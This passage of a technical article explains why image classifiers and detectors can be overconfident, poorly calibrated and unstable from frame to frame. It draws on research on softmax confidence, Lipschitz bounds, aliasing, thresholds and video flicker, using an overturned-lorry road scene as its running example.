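where s_k and a_k are fixed numbers. The gap between the leading label and any other is α times the difference between their slopes, plus a constant, so it grows in proportion to α. Suppose the score for "building" rises by 2.0 for each unit of α and the score for "lorry" by 1.5, but "lorry" has a head start of 3. The gap in favour of "building" is then 0.5α − 3. It reaches 5 at α = 16 and 10 at α = 26, which gives confidences of 99.3% and 99.995%, although nothing about the image has become more like a building.

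Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides every score by a constant before applying softmax, only delays this rise in confidence. With a constant of 2, the gap in the example reaches 5 at α = 26 instead of 16. Hein and colleagues also proved that, far from the training data, another kind of network, whose scores depend on the distance from stored training examples, assigns nearly equal probabilities to the classes. The result therefore follows from how ReLU networks are built and does not apply to every classifier.

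The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, as the paper acknowledges, because pixel values have a maximum and no camera can deliver an image with α = 1,000. To test how much of the effect remains in valid images, Hein and colleagues first multiplied images of random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They then clipped the pixels back into the valid range. Depending on the network, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. Valid images can therefore produce unjustifiably high confidence, but these ones are very unusual. Multiplying evenly spread noise by 8.1 and clipping it leaves about 88% of the values at their maximum, so the picture is mostly white.

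Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that magnified inputs give a misleading picture of the problem. Magnifying an input moves it outwards, which is the obvious way to get far from the data in a diagram with two axes, but real scenes become unfamiliar by containing different things. A lorry on its side, for example, has the same range of pixel values as an upright one.

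Hein and colleagues' measurements on real photographs are more relevant to road scenes. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test pictures, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.74 on classrooms, although none of its ten labels fits a number or a classroom. They also trained a version to spread its probability evenly over the labels when shown noise. Its confidence dropped from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers, but stayed at about 0.74 on classrooms. Photographs of rooms share edges, surfaces and colours with the training pictures, and training on noise does not stop a network from responding to them.

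### Confidence from a fragment

If familiar details can raise the score of a wrong label, it matters how few are enough. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) measured this by repeatedly masking the pixel that contributed least to a network's confidence, until they had a minimal set of pixels that kept the confidence above a chosen threshold. For larger images they masked pixels in batches, which may leave somewhat larger sets than necessary.

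Researchers tested three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, whose pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels. On average, the networks reached 99% confidence with fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50, scattered over a black or grey square. When the researchers kept exactly 5% of each test picture, a ResNet-18 labelled 94.8% of the fragments correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full pictures, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the fragments. Four people who saw the same kind of fragments got 19.2% right, when guessing would have scored 10%. The choice of pixels matters, because the network's accuracy on a random 5% was no better than guessing.

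The same happened with Inception-v3 on ImageNet photographs, where an average of 9% of the image was enough for 90% confidence. These pixels often lay outside the object. They were mostly on the plate and table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were in the sky for a traffic light and a street sign.

The high confidence in this experiment may be an accident of masking, because a picture with 95% of its pixels masked is unlike anything in training. Carter and colleagues tested this by training new networks on only the fragments. These networks labelled the fragments of unseen test pictures about as accurately as ordinary networks label whole pictures, which suggests that the fragments contain real statistical patterns. This evidence is not conclusive, because the procedure kept the pixels that best supported the first network's label. The positions of those pixels may therefore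 indicate the label, and a new network could learn to use them. Other networks trained on whole pictures labelled one ResNet-18's fragments correctly only 26 to 29% of the time, so a fragment that is sufficient for one network is usually not sufficient for another.

The experiment shows that a network can be highly confident when the image contains no recognizable object. It also has some bearing on ordinary errors, because the sufficient sets of pixels were smaller for pictures the networks labelled wrongly than for those they labelled correctly. This is surprising, since the networks were less confident in their wrong answers, and lower confidence should mean that more pixels are needed to reach the threshold.

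Suppose the overturned lorry's roof faces the car and fills most of the detector's box, while the cab and wheels are out of view. A large, flat, pale rectangle with straight edges might give "building" a score of 8, "road sign" a score of 2 and "lorry" a score of 1. The confidence in "building" is then 0.997. A person would notice that the building has no windows and stands in the middle of a motorway. A network uses these clues only if training has given them weight, which is unlikely if few of the training pictures showed pale rectangles that were not buildings.

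Pearce and colleagues describe a related fault called feature overlap. The last layer before the scores reduces an image to a short list of numbers, and two very different images can produce nearly the same list. No calculation on those numbers can then tell the images apart. To find out how much this matters, the researchers trained networks on one of five image collections and tested whether various uncertainty measures could distinguish its pictures from those of the other four. They scored each measure by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%.

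A measure based on softmax averaged 88.4%, and a measure of how far the last layer's numbers lay from those of the training pictures averaged 92.6%. Pearce and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to softmax being too confident outside the training data, and the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap. The 7.4-point figure assumes that their distance measure was about as good as it could be, and most of it comes from the two hardest collections. On the two simplest, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, softmax was the larger cause. But if the overlap explanation is right for complex photographs, replacing softmax would not be enough to make a network unsure about the roof.

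### Calibration on ordinary and unusual scenes

Researchers usually summarize how poorly calibrated a network is, meaning how far its confidence departs from how often it is right, with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a network's answers into bins by confidence, take the difference in each bin between average confidence and accuracy, and average those differences over all the answers:

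ECE = Σ (n_j / n) · |accuracy_j − confidence_j|

where n_j is the number of answers in bin j and n is the total. Because it is an average, it says little about rare cases. Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.9 to 10,000 ordinary objects and gets 9,000 of them right, and gives the same confidence to 100 objects in unusual configurations and gets 40 right. Its accuracy over the whole set is 89.5%, so the ECE is only half a percentage point. On the unusual objects, the confidence is too high by 50 points.

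Temperature scaling cannot correct this, because it divides every score by the same constant, which is fitted to a particular set of pictures. If those pictures show ordinary scenes, the constant may be wrong for unusual ones.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older networks with three newer ones on ImageNet photographs and on 97 altered or newly collected versions of them. Most of these versions added blur, noise, fog or similar damage at five levels of severity. The older networks were already overconfident on the original photographs and became more so as the damage increased. The newer ones were underconfident on ordinary pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older and less accurate network. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set of mostly conventional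 photographs, the ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

The newer networks' better calibration under changed conditions comes from two errors cancelling out. These networks were underconfident on ordinary pictures, and changed conditions made all the networks more confident relative to their accuracy. Recalibrating the newer networks on ordinary pictures removes the underconfidence that offset this shift. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised the ECE of EVA, another newer network, by 0.034 at the highest level of image damage. An engineer who calibrates a network on normal traffic may therefore make it worse calibrated on a very different scene.

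The newer networks' advantage also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained some of them on photographs of skin lesions. Calibration then worsened for every network design as the pictures became more damaged. The researchers infer that the advantage on ImageNet comes from earlier training on huge numbers of similar photographs. Road scenes are common on the web but overturned lorries are not, so it isn't clear whether the ImageNet result or the skin-lesion result better predicts calibration on an overturned lorry. The study also did not vary pose, which is a different kind of change from blur or fog.

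### Confidence in vision-language models

A vision-language model can state its confidence as a number when asked, or its developers can read the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared these two measures in models with about two billion parameters, using photographs of food and four possible answers. In severe darkness, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, while its stated confidence stayed at about 0.87.

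The word probabilities were more useful, but not equally so in every condition. Where Qwen2-VL made between 7 and 13 errors in about 100 answers, a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 91 to 96% of the time. In severe darkness this fell to 62%, with a margin of error that included 50%, the level expected by chance. The samples are small, and some of the paper's highest figures rest on a single wrong answer. The constant stated confidence may also be partly due to how Ferdous worded the request. But the problem was not confined to small models, though all the models tested are now old. Ferdous cites a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues in which GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus also stayed overconfident on noisy, blurred and compressed images.

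Calibration can look much better when a model only has to choose between labels. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 3 percentage points on four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches and photographs chosen for their difficulty. An average like this may hide much larger errors on rare scenes.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that letting a model reason in text before it answers worsened the calibration of its answer probabilities in most tests. For InternVL3-9B on a set of visual mathematics problems, the expected calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. One possible reason is that the answer follows almost automatically from the reasoning, so it gets a high probability even if the reasoning began with a misread image. A better measure of confidence was how often the answers agreed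 when the model was asked the same question several times. Reasoning improved the calibration of this measure in all 16 comparisons, but a car with five seconds to act may not have time for repeated answers.

A low ECE does not show that the confidence depends on the image, either. A hand review of 1,000 answers in *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that the main source of confident errors was visual hallucination, in which the model reports details that are absent or misperceived. The paper proposes a training method to improve calibration, but *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that this method lowered the ECE without making the stated confidence more responsive to the quality of the model's reasoning. Across the models and methods tested, confidence responded least to the quality of the visual part of that reasoning. A model that mistakes the roof for a wall could therefore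 state much the same confidence as one that reads it correctly.

### The warning that confidence still carries

Confidence is nevertheless lower on wrong answers than on right ones in most experiments. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a CIFAR-10 network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%, but a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 93% of the time. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, this was true 87% of the time. Confidence was also higher for a random test picture than for a random unrelated photograph of a scene 95% of the time for the CIFAR-10 network and 91% for the CIFAR-100 one. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that confidence is a poor estimate of the probability of being right but is useful for ranking answers.

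Pearce and colleagues explain why a formula with no place for "none of these" should work even this well. Training shapes the last layer to respond to whatever distinguishes one label from another. An unfamiliar image usually has fewer of those features, or has them in combinations that did not occur in training, and both tend to reduce the gaps between scores. Under simplifying assumptions, they express this as

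confidence = 1 / [1 + (K − 1) · exp(−m · (1/(K − 1) + c))]

where K is the number of labels, m is the strength of the features and c, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely their combination matches the typical pattern for the chosen label. With ten labels, m = 10 and c = 0.9, the confidence is 0.9996. Halving the strength lowers it to 0.95, and lowering c to 0.5 as well brings it down to 0.70.

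The formula suggests that the two sides of the lorry could produce different results. The underside shows wheels and axles, which are strong features of a lorry but in an odd arrangement, so the confidence may drop and give a useful warning. The roof is more dangerous because a plain pale rectangle could be both a strong feature of a building and a close match to a building's usual pattern, so the wrong answer could come with high confidence.

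Most of the evidence for this warning comes from tests in which the unfamiliar pictures belong to a different collection, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. Pearce and colleagues caution that confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar input, which include known objects in strange poses. The percentages are also less reassuring in practice than they seem. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, a random test picture had a higher confidence than a random classroom picture 87% of the time, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the test pictures also accepted 67% of the classroom pictures. Even that threshold would cause problems in a car. If it rejected 5% of ordinary detections, at ten frames a second it would raise a false alarm about every two seconds for each vehicle in view.

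## Why can recognition change sharply when the scene has barely changed?

In the lorry example, the car travels three metres between frames. From 150 metres away, that makes the lorry look about 2% larger, so a lorry 100 pixels wide in one frame is 102 pixels wide in the next. A person would describe both frames in the same words, but a network may label the first "lorry" and the second "building". Sometimes this happens because the two labels had almost equal scores, and sometimes because the scores change a lot when the image changes a little.

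### Near-ties and steep scores

Suppose "lorry" scores 3.02 and "building" scores 3.00 in one frame, and a little sensor noise raises the score for "building" by 0.03 in the next. The label changes to "building", but if these are the only two labels, the confidence in "lorry" drops only from 50.5% to 49.8%. Software that reads the confidence can therefore detect that the evidence was evenly balanced in both frames.

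Now suppose the scores are 5 and 2 in one frame and 1.5 and 3 in the next. The confidence in "lorry" falls from 95% to 18%. The leading label has high confidence in both frames, so we can't tell from either frame alone that the answer is unstable. The two fox frames of Zheng and colleagues are an example of this, since a near-tie cannot explain a rise from 27% to 63%.

### How far an image can change before the label does

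The Lipschitz constant puts a number on steepness. It is an upper limit, L, on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If s_k(x) is the score that a network gives label k for image x, and d is the distance between x and another image x′, then

|s_k(x′) − s_k(x)| ≤ L · d

The usual distance between two images is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. In the examples here, pixel values run from 0 to 1.

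Let m be the margin, or the gap between the highest score and the second highest. When the image changes by d, the leading score can fall by at most L·d and the runner-up can rise by at most L·d. The new gap is therefore at least m − 2L·d, which stays above zero as long as

d < m / (2L)

Every other label starts further behind, so none of them can overtake the leader either. With m = 3 and L = 10, no change smaller than 3/20, or 0.15, can alter the label. A change of exactly 0.15 could lower the leader's score by 1.5 and raise the runner-up's by 1.5, leaving them tied.

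The safe distance shrinks when the top scores are nearly tied, which makes m small, or when the scores are steep, which makes L large. A margin of 0.03 with L = 0.1 also gives 0.15, so a wide margin alone is not evidence of stability. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, points out that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin than a limited one and still lose it within a far smaller distance. A network that labels a scene "building" with a confidence of 0.997 could therefore lose that confidence by the next frame.

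A distance of 0.15 is also smaller than it sounds. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and if all of them change equally, each can move by only about a tenth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the lorry's roof is a pale rectangle 50 pixels tall that differs from the road by 0.5 in each colour, moving it sideways by one pixel changes one column of pixels at each end. The distance is then √75, or about 8.7, nearly 60 times the safe distance, although a person could hardly see the difference.

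Other versions of the bound use slightly different constants. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) limits how fast the whole list of scores can change, rather than each score separately, which gives a safe distance of m/(√2·L). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a general theorem for a family of distance measures. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) directly estimates how fast the gap between two scores can change, which can give a larger safe distance. For example, if brighter light raises the scores for "lorry" and "building" by 2 each, the gap between them stays the same, but the m/(2L) formula has to allow for it shrinking by 4.

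For large networks these bounds are usually loose, meaning that the distance they guarantee is much smaller than the distance at which the label really changes. Computing the exact constant of a large network is rarely practical, so a common method is to find a limit for each layer and multiply the limits. If each of 50 layers can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 640 million, and a margin of 3 guarantees the label only for changes below about two billionths. This method assumes that every layer stretches most in exactly the direction in which the previous layer did, which hardly ever happens. The constant also has to hold for every possible input, so if the network's output changes steeply near even one image that no camera would record, the guarantee shrinks for all images. Training that keeps L small makes the bounds more useful, but for an ordinary network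 a tiny bound neither rules out a change of label nor predicts one, so experiments are needed to find out how often labels do change.

### Pixels skipped between layers

The best-studied experiments shift the image by one pixel. Many vision networks are convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small pattern detectors across the image and records how strongly each one responds at every position. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the responses should move with it, and their total over all positions should stay the same. Researchers commonly assumed that this made convolutional networks insensitive to small shifts.

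But most of these networks save computation by keeping only some positions between layers, typically every second one. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows the effect on a row of eight responses: 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, a common operation, takes the larger of two neighbours, moves along two places and repeats, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one place, the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so the total doubles although only the position of the pattern has changed.

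Many networks keep a layer's responses at only some positions, and sampling too sparsely causes a distortion that signal-processing engineers call aliasing. The same effect makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. According to the sampling theorem, samples preserve a signal only if they are taken at least twice as often as its fastest variation repeats. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, proved that when a layer's responses vary slowly enough to meet this condition, their total over the kept positions does not change when the image shifts. Sharp responses break the condition, and successive layers skip more and more positions. InceptionResNetV2 ends up keeping one position in 60 in each direction, so its architecture guarantees exactly the same total for only one shift in 3,600.

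Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. Two versions of ResNet50, from different software libraries, changed their label for 20% and 29% of the photographs. In a milder test, they moved the cropping window by one pixel, a kind of variation used in training, and the figures fell to 6% and 14%. Enlarging the small photographs from 100 pixels to 101 also changed many labels. The lorry changes in a similar way between frames.

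To check whether near-ties could explain the results, the two researchers also measured how far the probability of the original label moved. For ResNet50 on the black background, it moved by about 9 percentage points on average, including the photographs whose label stayed the same. If near-ties were the only cause, this figure would have been close to zero, so scores that change steeply must be part of the cause. But the average doesn't show how many of the label changes came from near-ties.

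Sensitivity depended strongly on how typical a photograph was, which Azulay and Weiss measured by its similarity to the ten nearest training photographs. In the milder test, labels almost never changed for the most typical photographs but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. People tend to photograph a dog close up and in the centre of the frame, and training on shifted copies of such pictures seems to teach a network to tolerate shifts only in similar pictures. If this also holds for detectors on the road, the overturned lorry's unusual pose makes a wrong label more likely and also makes any label, right or wrong, less stable.

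Zhang's remedy is to blur the responses before skipping any, so that each kept position also reflects its neighbours. In the row of eight, applying a blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ after the maximum gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75 four times after it, and both rows add up to 3. With a slightly wider blur, ResNet50 gave two differently shifted copies of a photograph the same label 91.3% of the time, up from 89.2%. Its accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, which was a surprise because blurring discards detail. In short clips where noise, blur, weather or movement alters a picture slightly from frame to frame, the label changed between consecutive frames 6.9% of the time, down from 7.9%. The method needs little extra computation, but about four fifths of the disagreement between shifted copies remained.

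When Azulay and Weiss tested networks with this blur on small photographs against a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the non-linear functions between layers, which can sharpen responses again after the blur has smoothed them. In their example, a single bright point produces the values 0, 4, 4, 0 after blurring and skipping. If the point moves by one place, the values become 1, 6, 1, 0. The blur keeps the total at 8 in both rows, but a unit that responds only to values above 5 responds only to the second. They also trained a network with no skipping on the small CIFAR-10 pictures. It was perfectly stable under shifts and about as accurate as a version with skipping, which is strong evidence that skipping caused the instability. Removing skipping would require too much computation for large images.

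*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends the treatment to the non-linear functions. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) instead uses the responses to choose which positions to keep, so that the same ones are kept after a shift. That paper tested circular shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side reappears on the other. No camera produces such a shift, because when a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture and something new enters. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated this by moving a cropping window within a larger photograph. After a random one-pixel move, the alias-free network kept its label 99.1% of the time and ResNet50 94.5%. When they searched for the most harmful one-pixel move, the figures were 97.3% and 86.5%. So the alias-free network is also more stable than ResNet50 under realistic shifts, but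 it loses the perfect stability it has under circular ones.

### Details that enter or leave the view

If a network's label depends on a few details near the edge of a picture, cropping a thin strip of pixels can remove those details and change the label. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, searched for such cases in 500 ImageNet photographs. They cut out every possible square of a given size and gave each one to three networks, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five. They called a square a fragile recognition image if moving it by one pixel, or making it two pixels smaller, switched the network between a right answer and a wrong one. For ResNet, almost 2% of squares were fragile when they were 80% as wide as the photograph's shorter side, and almost 8% were fragile when they were 20% as wide.

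Using a small network trained on CIFAR-10, researchers distinguished this fault from ordinary sensitivity to shifts. They enlarged the area over which the network pooled its responses to cover the whole picture, so that an object's position should no longer matter. They first tested 12-pixel pictures on a black background, where a shift moves the object without removing any of it. The larger pooling area reduced the share of one-pixel shifts that changed the label from 75% to 10%. They then moved a 12-pixel window across a picture, so that pixels entered on one side and left on the other. About 65% of the windows were still fragile, only about 10% fewer than with the original pooling area.

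A 12-pixel window loses a twelfth of its content with every step. A camera frame loses far less, so the figure of one in 50 for large squares is a better guide than the 65% figure. Across the two tests, though, the same network had become stable when objects moved but remained fragile when the visible content changed. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that patterns at the border appear or disappear and alter the pooled responses. This would fit Carter and colleagues' finding that a small set of scattered pixels can be enough for high confidence, but neither experiment shows that the lost strip contained those pixels. On a motorway, the decisive detail might be the lorry's wheels, and if another car briefly hides them, the network may be left with only a pale rectangle to classify.

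The same changes affect people less. Srivastava and colleagues took 40 pairs of squares in which a slight reduction in size had made a network fail, and showed the two squares in each pair to separate groups of 20 people. People's success rates differed by 14.5% on average, while the network's confidence differed by 56%. The comparison favours people because the researchers chose pairs on which the network had failed. It also compares a success rate with a confidence, which are different measures. Human recognition drops suddenly too, but in much smaller fragments and in different places.

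Detectors show the same fault in at least a few cases. When Srivastava and colleagues moved a 200-pixel window down by one row, the boxes and labels from a YOLO detector changed dramatically. The paper gives only selected examples, so it doesn't show how common such changes are.

### Thresholds and overlapping boxes

A detector's output can jump even when its scores change smoothly, because the software that processes those scores makes all-or-nothing decisions. With two labels and a confidence threshold of 0.5, a change of 0.08 in the gap between their scores can lower the confidence for a lorry from 0.51 to 0.49, and the software then discards the detection. This step has no finite Lipschitz constant, since an arbitrarily small change in confidence can switch the output from one to zero. Making the network less steep reduces how often the confidence crosses the threshold but does not remove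 the jump.

*Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, calls a brief miss of this kind "detector flicker". The object remains visible, but motion blur, a partial obstruction, or a change in lighting or size pushes the detector's confidence below the threshold for a frame. If the tracker then drops the object and has to confirm it again, the one-frame miss becomes a gap of several frames.

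The clean-up step for overlapping boxes adds further jumps, because it deletes any box that overlaps a more confident one by more than a set amount. For example, a detector might draw a box labelled "lorry" with a confidence of 0.61 and another over nearly the same area labelled "building" with 0.60. If the step ignores labels when it compares boxes, only the "lorry" box survives. If the "lorry" confidence drops by 0.02, only the "building" box survives, possibly with a different size and position. The tracker receives no sign that the two confidences were close, because the other box has been deleted.

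The overlap limit can also change the number of objects detected. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a detector places two boxes of equal size on one lorry, each 100 pixels wide, with one shifted sideways from the other. At a shift of 33 pixels, they overlap by 0.504 and the weaker box is removed. At 34 pixels, they overlap by 0.493 and both remain, so the detector reports two lorries instead of one.

Very little has to change in the scene for such jumps to occur. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, attribute differing detections on similar-looking frames to small distortions such as sensor noise and changes in lighting. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) reports an experiment that removed the likely causes one at a time. The researchers filmed motionless 3D models, turned off video compression and replaced flickering fluorescent light with steady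 light. Each step made the detections steadier, but the number of detected objects still varied noticeably from frame to frame. The remaining variation presumably came from camera noise, which would be enough to move a borderline confidence score across a threshold. Scores that change steeply in response to small changes in the image could also have contributed, and object counts alone cannot distinguish this effect from that of borderline scores.

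### What transformers share with older networks

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Many newer systems use transformers, which share the problem of skipped pixels and have some additional causes of sensitivity to small shifts. A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is mathematically the same as a convolution that keeps only one position in 16. If the lorry moves by a pixel, every patch along its outline changes. Transformers also add a code for each patch's place in the image, and neither this code nor the standard attention step, which relates the patches to one another, preserves shifts.

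Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt a transformer called XCiT-Small to remove these causes. The original kept its label after 91.4% of random circular shifts and the rebuilt version after 99.5%, while accuracy hardly changed (82.0% and 81.8%). When a photograph counted as correct only if the network labelled it correctly at each of 169 small shifts, the original scored 70.9% and the rebuilt version 81.3%. Training the rebuilt version took 487 hours instead of 69 on the same machine, mostly because of the extra filtering.

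Their more realistic tests also included a plain vision transformer, ViT-Base. It lost more accuracy than any other network compared when a cropping window moved by up to six pixels, but did surprisingly well when the image moved by up to one pixel in fractional steps. Like the networks of Srivastava and colleagues, it may be particularly sensitive to content entering and leaving at the edges. But the cropping test also involved larger movements, which could explain the difference instead.

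Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, tested the patch grid more directly on street scenes. DINOv3, a recent transformer, labelled every pixel of photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of urban road scenes. Ercan ran the network four times on each photograph, with the grid in a different position each time, and averaged the scores. The average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 52.9% to 53.5%, compared with 53.2% for averaging over four ordinary shifts. The position of the grid therefore had a small but measurable effect on this score. The test measured accuracy, not how often labels changed, so it may understate the instability at the outlines of objects. The four runs took 88 milliseconds per image instead of 21, which is most of the 100 milliseconds between frames in the lorry example.

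Large training sets have not reliably made labels steadier. In tests by Shifman and Weiss, DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, kept its label after 97.6% of realistic one-pixel shifts, compared with 94.5% for ResNet50. But OpenCLIP, trained on some two billion captioned images, managed only 94.4%, while the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L reached 97.9%. DINOv2's internal description of the image was less stable than its label. When the researchers used that description to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same category, a one-pixel shift changed the match about 15% of the time. Some of those changes must be near-ties, because several pictures of the same kind of dog can be almost equally similar to the original. Even so, a detector built on such a network may not be as steady as the network's ImageNet labels.

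Vision-language models, which usually contain a vision transformer, also change their answers after small shifts. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked models questions about photographs, then repeated each question after shifting the photograph sideways by up to 16 pixels, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the other. For five open models, at least one shift changed the answer on 11 to 24% of images, compared with 19% for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Any single shift changed only 4 to 8% of answers. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) used another set of questions and found that shifts changed at least one answer for 16 to 17% of images.

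Near-ties may explain part of this, because Rosenfeld and colleagues took these figures from a benchmark of questions chosen to be difficult for such models. But they also describe a clearly steep change. When asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched from "yes" to "no" after a two-pixel shift, and the probability of its answer changed greatly rather than staying near one half. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old, and newer models may be steadier.

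The all-or-nothing decisions applied to a network's output depend less on its architecture. DETR and its successors, a leading family of transformer detectors, learn to produce one box per object, so they do not need to remove overlapping boxes. But systems that use them normally still apply a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a lorry whose score wavers around that value will still appear and disappear.

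## How often does recognition flicker in real video?

Published measurements of flicker range from under 1% to about 30%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count. Suppose a network labels five consecutive frames of the overturned lorry "lorry", "lorry", "building", "lorry" and "lorry". The label changes in two of the four pairs of neighbouring frames (50%). In three of those pairs the first frame is right, and in two of those three the second is right too (67%). If a clip counts as correct only when every frame is correct, this clip scores zero.

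### Label changes in artificial sequences

Hendrycks and Dietterich counted label changes in ImageNet-P, a set of artificial sequences that they made from ImageNet photographs. Each sequence has more than 30 frames and alters one photograph a little at a time. In one kind, the picture slides sideways by a pixel per frame. In others it slowly tilts, brightens, blurs or fills with snow. For m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

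flip probability = (number of frames whose label differs from the previous frame's) / [m(n − 1)]

Two of the ten kinds of sequence add fresh random noise to every frame, so in those each frame's label is compared with the label of the clean first frame. Hendrycks and Dietterich then divide a network's flip probability by AlexNet's on the same kind of sequence and call the result the flip rate. A flip rate of 50% therefore means that the network's label changes half as often as AlexNet's, which may be far less than half the time. Zhang's figures for how often the blurred ResNet50 changed its label are plain flip probabilities.

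The flip probability measures only how stable the labels are, not whether they are right. The sequences also vary less than real footage. Every frame comes from the same photograph, so nothing can pass in front of the object and the object cannot turn to show another side.

### One neighbouring frame at a time

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, moved the test to real video. They took 56,209 frames from a large collection of YouTube clips that each feature one object, and added the five frames before and after each one at 15 frames a second. The furthest neighbour is thus a third of a second away. They trained 12 network designs on the task, once from scratch and once starting from a version already trained on ImageNet, which gave 24 networks. Their measure is the accuracy on a neighbouring frame x′ when the network has labelled the first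 frame x correctly:

robustness = P(f(x′) = y | f(x) = y)

The condition is necessary because neighbouring frames are equally difficult on average. Plain accuracy would be about the same on both frames, because new errors would cancel out those that disappear.

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) found that the loss was small, about 3% for the best networks on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Networks were steadier on frames closer together in time, and more accurate networks were steadier overall. Across the 24 networks, steadiness in video correlated at 0.97 with steadiness under small image shifts, but at only 0.65 with steadiness under random noise. This fits the evidence that small shifts disrupt networks that skip pixels between layers. It does not prove that shifts cause the flicker, because more accurate networks did better on both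 tests, which would produce a correlation anyway.

Gu and colleagues also found that between frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in any pixel value averaged 213 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A change that large happens when an edge moves and a dark pixel becomes a light one. Researchers who study attacks usually limit the change to 16 steps per pixel. Less than 0.01% of the frame pairs in which a right answer became a wrong one were within that limit, so a guarantee against such small attacks does not cover ordinary flicker.

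### The worst of about twenty similar frames

Nobody had checked the neighbouring frames in that test by eye. If the camera swung round or the object moved fast, the neighbour might have looked very different, making even a small loss hard to interpret. To address this, Shankar and colleagues picked one frame at random from each of several thousand videos and took up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four trained reviewers then compared each neighbour with the chosen frame. The reviewers rejected a pair if the movement, background or blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. They saw one pair at a time because people who watch a run of frames can overlook large changes.

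The reviewers looked at 71,660 pairs and kept 57,897 images in 3,139 sets, each typically with 20 similar neighbours. The sets form two datasets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust with 1,109 sets and YTBB-Robust with 2,030. YTBB-Robust reuses some of the frames Gu and colleagues chose. Reviewers also had to add missing labels to 834 of the YouTube frames, about 41% of those they kept, so the unreviewed labels were a real source of error.

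Shankar and colleagues scored networks by pm-k accuracy, where "pm" stands for plus or minus and k is the number of frames on each side:

pm-k accuracy = (sets in which the network labels every similar frame within k frames correctly) / (all sets)

A single wrong frame makes the whole set count as wrong. The drop is the accuracy on the chosen frames minus the pm-10 accuracy. The labels are broad, such as "dog", so a switch between two breeds does not count as an error.

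All 45 classifiers the researchers tested lost accuracy. The paper's abstract gives median drops of 16 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The medians calculated from the appendix's results for each network are about 17 and 15 points, so 10 probably understates the typical drop on YTBB-Robust's YouTube clips. The networks date from 2019 or earlier, so the results are best treated as historical.

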